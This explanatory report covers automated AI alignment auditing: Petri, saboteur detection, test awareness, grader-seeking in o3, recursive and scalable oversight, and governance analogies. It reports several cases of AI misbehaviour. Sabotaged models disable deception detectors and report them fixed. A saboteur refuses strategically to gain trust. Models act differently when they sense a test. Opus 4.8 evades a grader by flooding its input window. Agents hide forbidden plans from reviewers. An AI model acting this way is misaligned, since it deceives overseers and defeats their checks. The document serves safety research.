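3. The target gets to work. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses, so if the target sends an email, nothing leaves the simulation. The auditor can also rewind the conversation to try another approach, or write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue.
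4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
5. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most worrying ones.

Petri works on all the seeds in parallel, so a researcher can try out a new idea in minutes. This made it easy for Anthropic to vary the whistleblowing scenario one detail at a time. Models reported wrongdoing much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act. Some tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests they were partly following a familiar kind of story.

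The scores mean little on their own. A model's average score for misaligned behaviour depends on how many of the seeds tend to elicit misbehaviour, so an average of 0.15 doesn't mean that the model misbehaves 15% of the time. Comparing models on the same seeds makes more sense. Anthropic did this for 14 models with 111 seeds, and called the results "very provisional".

Petri covers many behaviours, but none in much depth. In December 2025 Anthropic released a companion tool called Bloom, which generates a set of tests for one behaviour that the researcher chooses. Anthropic wanted a faster way to write tests because they go out of date, for example when they end up in the training data of new models. A researcher might use Petri to notice a problem and Bloom to study it closely.

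### Finding faults that researchers put there

Researchers can use planted errors to test auditing agents as well as AI reviewers. They train a fault into a model and see whether an auditor finds it without being told about it. Anthropic first tried this with teams of human researchers, who had to discover a goal it had trained a model to hide. An agent can repeat such a test from scratch any number of times, while people can attempt it only once because afterwards they know the answer.

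In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic tested three agents this way.

| Agent | What it had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Discover the hidden goal from the earlier human exercise | Succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when many runs were pooled |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that researchers named | In 88% of runs, the test told models with the behaviour from models without it |
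| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for anything worrying | Found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours |

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which give partial information about what happens inside a model. The investigator often stuck to an early guess. Pooling runs helped because different runs made different guesses. But if the runs were independent, four would give a 43% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 75%. Anthropic pooled many runs and succeeded 42% of the time, so either the runs tended to fail in the same way or the pooling step sometimes discarded the right answer.

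The evaluation agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, which people would also find hardest to notice without help. The red-teaming agent was tested on only ten behaviours, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It also produced many possibly worrying transcripts that a person had to go through. The models behind all three agents are long out of date, and newer ones would probably do better on the same tests.

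It is less clear how well any agent would find faults that nobody planted. Researchers can implant only behaviours they have thought of and can describe, but training may accidentally produce faults that nobody has thought to look for. Implanting a behaviour may also leave traces that make it easier to find. Anthropic acknowledges that its implanted behaviours may be unrepresentative, and that it used the hidden-goal model both to develop and to test the investigator.

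In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours, which it describes as a benchmark for measuring progress in auditing. A larger set gives a more precise estimate of how often auditors miss implanted faults, but it doesn't make those faults more like natural ones.

Auditing agents do find natural faults. The red-teaming agent found several behaviours that Anthropic later described in its published assessment of Claude 4. These discoveries show that the agents are useful, but not what share of faults they miss, because nobody knows how many others there were.

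### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code and generate training data for later Claude models, so a model disposed to harm the company would have many opportunities to do so. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Anthropic's usual audit would detect such a model before release.

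Researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions for comparison. Petri ran its standard audit, which generates about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Bowman, who plays the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from Petri's output. Bowman got all five models right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

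Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three, the version trained to do as much damage as possible. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, which the judge had nearly always scored correctly, but it was lost when Petri combined them. If 20 transcripts out of 2,100 score 1.0 instead of 0.2, the average rises by less than 0.01. Yet a single transcript can be damning. In one, an engineer asked the model to repair a crashing program that watched for deceptive AI behaviour. The model made the program's detection functions return empty lists, which disabled detection, and reported that the program was fixed.

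All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved erratically more often than the public version of Claude, which helped to hide the saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent would have succeeded alone if the models had been compared with the public Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even so, an auditing tool should report the number of extreme transcripts as well as the average. Adding that number would be much easier than fixing a failure to provoke the sabotage at all.

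The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. An auditor with a 50% chance of catching each such model would still catch all three one time in eight. The saboteurs were also easy to catch in some ways, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing and they sometimes sabotaged work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. When the auditor supplied the words "The next time I'm deployed", one of them continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues warn that this technique may work only on models trained with the artificial method used in their study.

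A model that deliberately does slightly poor work would be much harder to catch, because each transcript would seem to show an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks with what it is capable of. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

One transcript also showed how a saboteur could pass an audit. A simulated employee pressed the model to release another AI system without permission, and it refused. The refusal looked exemplary, but the auditor could also read the model's private reasoning, in which it had considered that the request might be a test and that refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later.

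### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Simulated scenarios often contain giveaways, such as users who talk oddly or a secret file that is suspiciously easy to find. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to remove them by rewriting the seeds with more background detail, which left the auditor less to invent, and by adding a second AI model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look unrealistic to be rewritten.

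On Claude models, the two changes together reduced test awareness by a median of 47.3%. Rewriting the seeds alone reduced it by 21.7%, and the checker alone by 37.2%. These figures count only cases where a model's written reasoning mentioned a test. Anthropic had no firm evidence on how much the changes reduced cases where a model recognized a test without mentioning it.

More realism also made the scores easier to misread. Several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, which might have looked like better behavior to anyone who saw only the scores. But when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the bait, which now appeared later and among more mundane material.

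Some clues that a model is being tested can't be removed without spoiling the test. For example, an auditor has to offer a model unusual authority to find out whether the model would abuse it, even though the offer may suggest a test.

Another approach is to use real materials. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code that models work with in actual use. They measured realism by how often an audit transcript was mistaken for the real one when paired with a transcript from actual use, so a perfectly realistic audit would score 50%. The score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly, so the unrealistic tests may not have been very misleading, at least about that behaviour.

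Petri 3.0, released in May 2026, has an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs, Dish runs the target model inside the same software that surrounds it in real use, with that software's own instructions and tools, and the auditor talks to the target as a human user would.

Test awareness can also make models behave worse in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models handled these situations worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it the right purpose and telling it a wrong one moved its success rate substantially in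 opposite directions.

A newer model did respond to simply being told that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's models in an environment with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, then added one line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The effect may not typically be this large, because peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, tested one environment, and picked the added line as the most "telling" of the prompt changes in an earlier post.

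These results mean that an auditor can't apply a standard correction for test awareness and has to measure the effect for each model. By November 2026 that was becoming urgent. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internals, and a judge model then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high is supposed to mean that awareness affected the model's behaviour. But cheema notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit's results are too favourable or too harsh.

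### Outside auditors with the same tool

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an early version of Petri when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, the institute has since made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri gives this outside evaluator a large, ready-made set of tests, but any blind spot in the tool can affect both Anthropic's audit and the government's.

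When Petri 3.0 came out, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, because it wanted people to see the results as neutral. The current version includes more than 170 seeds, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes it as a collaboration with the Institute's red team, which tries to make models misbehave. The handover helps prevent a developer from shaping the tests to suit its own models. But evaluators still have to choose an auditor model and a judge model, and the strongest candidates come from the companies under audit.

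### Who does what in a current assessment

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, a long report on how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, uses several kinds of evidence about alignment.

| Evidence | Source | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | AI auditor and AI judge | Slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 |
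| Monitoring of use inside Anthropic | Records of real work | Rare cases of working around safety controls, in under 0.01% of monitored outputs |
| External testing | An outside partner | The model used a security flaw to read files outside its test environment |
| Overall risk of catastrophic harm | Anthropic's judgement | "Low" rather than "very low" |

The comparison between models in the first row rests on AI scoring. So did Anthropic's announcement two months earlier, explicitly tied to the automated audit, that Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it did better on tests that somebody built. If a judge is equally harsh on every model, the comparison can still be right even though the scores are too high. It goes wrong if the new model has become better at recognising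 tests or at behaving in ways the judge approves of.

Anthropic also uses the scores in its wider case that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the alignment assessment and partly on other grounds, such as experience with earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

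Anthropic changed "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. People decided how much those incidents should count, and no audit score could have settled that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these system cards in detail, writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such decisions are "a function of vibes", informed by a lot of data, though he thinks most of them turn out well.

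In a model audit, people still write the scenarios, read the worst transcripts, follow up suspicious cases and decide whether to release the model. They have mostly stopped reading ordinary transcripts and rely on the judge model to assess them.

### How far judge models agree with people

There is little published evidence on how well these judges match human readers. In the guidance accompanying its article on safety evaluations, Anthropic advises developers to calibrate AI graders against experts' labels, report the agreement, consider using a different LLM from the one under test, and read a sample of transcripts by hand. The company followed part of this advice for Petri 2.0, where judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored 362 transcripts. But it reported no figure for how well the judges agreed with people, and the tests of judge panels showed that judges from different companies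 can make the same errors.

The saboteur test provides some indirect evidence, since the judge's scores for individual transcripts nearly always pointed to the sabotage. But most of that sabotage was blatant, and Treutlein and colleagues give no exact rate.

Human readers can also be wrong. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the flags looked like false alarms. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. A study of agreement would therefore need people who read carefully, preferably more than one for each transcript.

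Auditors who read only the highest-scoring transcripts will find the judge's false alarms but not its misses, and a small random sample of the rest can easily contain no misses. They could test for misses with less reading by planting transcripts that experts already know are bad and counting how many the judge flags. They could choose subtle cases, such as the refusal that the saboteur reasoned its way into for the wrong motives, and check whether the judge catches them both with and without access to the model's reasoning.

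## When the overseer depends on what it oversees

Judge models make mistakes too, and a developer with thousands of their verdicts to check may well give that job to another AI model. The result is recursive oversight, in which the AI systems that check other AI systems are themselves checked by AI. People may still make the final decision, but the information they rely on has passed through several layers of AI.

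An AI overseer can depend on the model it oversees in three ways. The model may help build or repair its own tests. The overseer may come from the same model family and share the model's tendencies. Earlier AI graders may also have shaped the overseer during training, so that it repeats their mistakes.

### A model that debugs its own tests

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the measurement of its own capabilities. Anthropic did not consider the risk significant because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

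The second reason is partly circular, because a model that had successfully tampered with its tests would also leave no evidence. But some of the evidence came from elsewhere, including tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The scores also count a little against tampering. Tampering to avoid stricter safeguards would lower them, yet Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds on Anthropic's short AI research tasks.

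An honest mistake is more likely than sabotage. Suppose the testing software crashes whenever an answer is in an unexpected format, and the model fixes this by skipping those answers. If most of them were wrong, the score goes up. Anthropic warns that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A second team could catch many such mistakes by reading the changes and rescoring a sample of answers by hand, which would take much less time than rebuilding the tests.

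### Judges from the same family

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, other Claude models were doing much of the reading for its alignment assessment.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and rate how concerning they were | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Run and score about 2,600 audit sessions | Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without harmlessness training |
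| Score about 1,000 conversations against Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's description of how the model should behave | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Review a draft of the alignment assessment | Claude Mythos Preview |

Researchers read many of the summaries and inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. Still, a Claude model's high rating of another may show only that Claude models are consistent with each other. Opus 4.7 was the judge in the constitution test, and Anthropic concedes that the scores "may inherit that model's biases", but doesn't think this explains much of Opus 4.8's strong result. It bases this on a test in which a model graded transcripts after being told that either Claude or another company's AI had produced them. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias towards Claude, while Opus 4.7 favoured Claude by up to 0.4 points out of 10.

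That bias is small, and it matters even less here because Anthropic was comparing Claude models with each other, so a general preference for Claude would raise all their scores. Shared reasoning is a bigger worry, because judge models tend to excuse mistakes they would make themselves. The self-preference test could not detect this because it changed only the label. A better test would use transcripts from several companies' models in which human experts had already marked the faults, and check whether a Claude judge misses more of the faults in Claude's transcripts than in the others.

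Outside testing makes the objection to same-family judges weaker for the assessment as a whole. Meridian Labs and the AI Security Institute ran Petri on Opus 4.8 and its competitors, using 346 scenarios and averaging the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 scored as the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of six measures. Its ranking therefore doesn't depend on Claude judges alone, though judges from different companies can share errors. The objection is still fair for Anthropic's own audit, which covered about four times as many scenarios.

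Mythos Preview's review of the draft shows that a reviewer from the same family can still be useful. The model, which had access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions, called the assessment broadly accurate but pointed out that no test specifically measured whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

The same exercise also shows how easily an AI reviewer can lose its independence. Unless Anthropic told the model to avoid earlier reviews, it found the one Claude had written for the previous system card and produced something very similar. The two reviews would then have agreed closely, but the second would have added almost nothing.

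### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what the developer wants or whatever the grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They made two copies each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one training run without safety training. They then trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs,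 while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents rather than the simpler method of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

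Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In every case, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The late version usually kept its promise when the grader wanted honesty and usually broke it when the leadership did. The difference in how often it kept its promise was 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

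Another explanation is that the late version was just better at learning from documents. To examine this, the researchers set four parties against each other in pairs over trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Over the training run, o3 sided more and more often with the grader against each of the others. Its choices between the other three changed much less, which is hard to explain by better learning alone.

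The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it often failed with the model trained to please users. They then tested a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. The grader's supposed taste in code shifted this model's behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the same model before that training.

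The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but they don't show how strongly today's models do so. They come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, the trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others, and o3 is an old model. Newer models show some signs of the same habit. Anthropic's review of Opus 4.8's training found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task.

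In one case from Anthropic's internal monitoring, an LLM grader kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests were failing. The model read the grader's script and found that the grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. It concluded that the grader was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed", and began producing enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of that range. Anthropic describes attempts to bypass LLM graders as very rare.

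In recursive oversight, this tendency can carry one model's blind spot into the next. If an AI grader can't recognise a certain kind of deception, training will reward models that deceive in that way whenever it helps them score well. A developer who then tests the new model with a similar judge will miss the deception again, and may use the new model as a grader. Tired human reviewers can spoil training by approving too much, but a shared blind spot can do so without any human carelessness. Anthropic says that its tests of Opus 4.8 did not reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. That makes it harder for a model to pass by learning the test, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the training graders and the judge share.

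### What adding layers does to the risk

Layers of AI can form a chain, in which each layer vouches for the next, or a stack, in which all the layers check the same thing. Adding layers has opposite effects in the two cases.

In a chain, people check one model, which checks a second, which checks a third. Suppose each layer has a 95% chance of being sound if the layer before it is sound, and no chance otherwise. The chance that all *n* layers are sound is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 77% for five layers and 60% for ten.

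In a stack, extra layers help, but only up to a point. Suppose each checker misses a given fault with probability *m*, independently of the others, except that with probability *s* they all share a flaw that hides it. The chance that *n* checkers all miss the fault is

*s* + (1 − *s*)·*m*ⁿ

The risk never falls below *s*, however large *n* gets. The table uses a miss rate of 20% and a 2% chance of a shared flaw.

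| Layers | Chain: chance that at least one layer is unsound | Stack: all miss the fault, no shared flaw | Stack: all miss the fault, 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 10 | 40% | below 0.001% | 2.00% |

With three checkers, most of the remaining risk already comes from the flaw they share, so adding one very different checker would help more than adding a fourth similar one.

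The chain calculation is too pessimistic if a later layer can repair an earlier failure. Let *r* be the chance that a layer is sound even though the one below it is not, perhaps because outside experts test each new model from scratch. If *p* is the chance that one layer is sound, the chance for the next layer is

0.95·*p* + *r*·(1 − *p*)

With *r* = 0.5, the fifth layer has a 91% chance of being sound, and longer chains hardly lower that figure because it settles at *r* ÷ (*r* + 0.05). Even a 50% chance of repair therefore keeps errors from accumulating. All these probabilities are invented, but a developer could estimate *r* by planting a flaw in one layer and checking whether the next layer inherits it.

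### The case for scalable oversight

Many researchers hope that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves with help from weaker or more trusted AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. It relies on answers often being easier to check than to produce. Google's Paper Assistant Tool, for example, invalidated a theorem by constructing a counterexample. Finding a counterexample may take great skill, but a much weaker mathematician can often confirm that it works. If the same is true of most work that AI systems do, an overseer can catch the mistakes of a somewhat more capable model.

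Recursive critique extends this idea to answers that people can't check directly. One AI model criticises the answer, a second criticises the criticism, and so on, until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. A person who can't judge a hundred-page proof may be able to judge whether line 12 follows from line 11. The person then needs to trust the models only to raise the right disputes.

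This works if each round is easier to judge than the one before and at least one critic points out the real fault. If the critics all share a blind spot, they may argue about something other than that fault. Some judgements, such as whether a research finding matters, are also hard to break into small steps.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how large a gap in ability oversight can tolerate. They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, and gave both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating in the game is *d* points above its opponent's, it wins with probability

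1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

They assumed that a model's rating in each game rises linearly with its general ability, except at the bottom, where models are too weak to play, and at the top, where they can't improve further. They fitted this pattern to four games, including a debate and one about hiding a backdoor in code.

They then calculated what happens when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

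A made-up example shows why intermediate steps can help. Suppose the stronger model is 400 points ahead of its overseer, but the overseer gets a 400-point bonus because checking is easier than doing. In a single step the two are evenly matched, so oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time because there are more chances to fail. Without the bonus, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and four steps less than 2%. So intermediate steps help only if checking is easier than doing, and even then there can be too many.

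These calculations also assume that a model can be trusted to oversee another once it has passed a check itself, and that it will then try to win. They don't allow for a flaw shared by every model in the chain, or for an overseer that secretly helps the model it is supposed to catch. The games also have clear winners, while an auditor may never find out whether a verdict was right. The paper's success rates are therefore probably more useful for comparing kinds of oversight than for predicting how often oversight will work.

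### Claude as an alignment researcher

The most encouraging experiment so far had AI agents repair other models' faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, across three to five benchmarks per fault.

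The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their top methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude, because the agents could learn from each result and submit the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods and then refine those methods themselves.

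Claude models did most of the checking too. One instance of Opus 4.8 approved the agents' code before training, another reviewed suspicious transcripts for cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the Petri tests. But researchers inspected each benchmark by hand, some benchmarks use fixed scoring rules instead of an AI judge, and the agents never saw the test questions. So there is good reason to believe that the agents reduced the faults as the benchmarks define them.

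It is less clear that they did so without side effects. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but in the full report, scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the automatic check. But if the true effect were zero, ten falls out of ten would be very unlikely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

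The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No reported method came from an attempt flagged as cheating. These figures cover only the cheating the monitors noticed, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to hide it. Planting known examples of cheating would show how much the monitors miss.

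In a further experiment, a weaker model helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples.

That is impressive, but the two scores aren't quite comparable. In the experiments on single faults, the researchers didn't use Petri to choose the methods, so it served as a fresh test. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, and the best of 50 attempts on any test will tend to do worse on a new one. The result shows that an AI researcher can quickly raise an AI auditor's score, but the score would also rise if the model had merely learned to score well with that auditor. Someone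 would have to test the model with a different auditor, or in real use, to find out whether its behavior had improved more generally. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning.

### Research without a score to aim for

Agents have done much worse on research that no benchmark can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who had written the submissions rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard to persuade that a different approach answers it, though they also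 know better than almost anyone where a superficial answer goes wrong.

These failures are compatible with Claude's success at repairing faults. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise and quick feedback on every attempt, and in tasks like that, checking the work is much easier than doing it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on the same two case studies, similarly distinguishes tasks with easily verifiable results from the rest of AI research. Alignment research includes both kinds. Chen and colleagues say their own approach could fail on faults that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, because the agents would have nothing to aim for.

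Weak research of this kind is especially problematic for recursive oversight because the next layer may receive only the write-up. Kirgis and colleagues used graders who already knew each question well. An AI judge without that knowledge might accept a confident account of a weak result. Researchers could easily test this by giving the write-ups from the two case studies to several judge models and counting how many they accept.

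## Rules for deciding what to delegate

An organisation that can't fully check the judgements it lets AI make needs rules about which judgements to hand over, and on what terms. Legislatures have long had a similar problem with government agencies. The US Congress creates agencies because it lacks the expertise to regulate technical subjects itself. But an agency that knows more than Congress can drift from its purpose because of internal pressures or too much industry influence. Caputo argues that administrative law, which constrains American agencies, offers lessons for delegating the governance of AI to AI systems.

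### What keeps an agency in check

| Tool | How it controls an agency | Caputo's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle | Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow | Clear guidance for a specific, limited task |
| Matters kept back | Congress must be extremely explicit if it wants an agency to decide a major question | Decisions that people make themselves or supervise closely |
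| Reasons on the record | The agency must consider all the evidence and give its true reasons | Stated reasons and a set decision process |
| Public comment | The agency must notify affected people and hear them before it makes a rule | A duty to take people's comments into account and answer them |
| Court review | Judges check that the agency followed the required steps | Human sign-off, helped by tools that inspect the model's reasoning |

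Judges can review decisions they lack the knowledge to make. A judge who knows no toxicology can strike down a chemical safety rule because the agency ignored half the studies. Similarly, people may be able to check how an AI system reached a decision even when they can't tell whether the decision is right.

Too much checking defeats the purpose of delegating, because Congress loses the benefit of an agency's expertise if it keeps intervening. American law on how much autonomy agencies should have is still changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them. According to Caputo, the Court's reason was that this deference gave agencies too much autonomy.

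### An AI that sets a risk threshold

AI developers need thresholds for deciding when a model is risky enough to require a comprehensive evaluation. Caputo first gives setting these critical risk thresholds as an example of a task people might keep for themselves or delegate only under close supervision. Caputo later suggests that delegating it could be reasonable if the AI gets clear guidance and follows a set process, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. The two suggestions are consistent if the AI does the research and people decide how much risk to accept.

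Suppose a company wants a threshold for when to run its full evaluation of biological risk. Its board sets the principle that a model needs the full evaluation whenever it might give an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. An AI system reviews the evidence and proposes a full evaluation for any model that scores above 60% on a quick screening test. It lists the studies it used and explains why it chose 60%. The company publishes the proposal, and a virologist objects that the test covers textbook knowledge but not help with failed experiments. The AI has to answer the objection or change the proposal. A named executive then accepts or rejects the threshold, and someone outside the team checks that each of these steps happened.

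The AI mainly contributes an estimate of how screening scores relate to real danger. But the choice between 60% and 50% also depends on how many unnecessary evaluations the company will pay for to avoid missing one dangerous model, which technical expertise can't settle. If the board's principle doesn't address that question, the AI will make the choice while appearing to do only technical work.

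### True reasons, and who plays the court

Agencies must give the real reasons for a decision, not plausible ones they thought of afterwards. Caputo hopes that tools for reading a model's internals and its written reasoning will eventually reveal more about an AI's reasons than anyone can know about an official's. For now, a model's public explanation can differ from its private reasoning, as when the saboteur's refusal looked exemplary until the auditors read that reasoning.

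*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require access to motives. Every important decision should come with the condition under which it would have been different, so that a third party can check it. In the threshold example, the AI might state that it would have proposed 70% without two specific lab studies. The company can remove those studies and run the AI again several times. If it still proposes 60%, the studies were not the deciding reason.

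An AI, unlike a government agency, can be rerun with part of its evidence removed, so in this respect it should be easier to hold an AI to its stated reasons than a person. But a model might detect the rerun, and passing the test shows only that the record predicts the model's behaviour. Lumbroso's examples of this approach come mostly from the author's own projects, so there is little evidence yet about how well it works elsewhere.

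Such conditions could also help the people who read the AI's reasons. Lumbroso cites research in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. People were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

People who overrule an AI should have to give checkable reasons too. Lumbroso describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that differed by race. The rules did not ensure that judges recorded their reasons in a form others could check, so the pattern emerged only in a later statistical study.

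A counterpart for the court is harder to find. A court is independent of the agency and can overturn its decisions. A company's board can overturn the decisions of the company's AI, but it isn't independent. An outside auditor is more independent but usually can't block a release. A regulator could have both the independence and the power, but if it relies on a similar LLM, it may repeat the mistakes it is supposed to catch.

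Courts also act only when somebody sues, but nobody has a reason to challenge a clean verdict until the model causes harm. Reviewers therefore need to look for missed faults themselves, for example by rechecking a random sample of clean verdicts.

### The case for delegating more

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future AI systems will do much of the work that regulation requires of companies, such as testing models, monitoring for incidents and writing transparency reports. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the tradeoff between safety and innovation. The possible savings are large. They cite an estimate that complying with financial crime rules costs $61 billion in the United States and Canada. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI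 Regulation*, go further and argue that AI systems can realistically comply with regulation only if algorithms steer them towards compliance throughout their life cycle, because manual methods are too slow.

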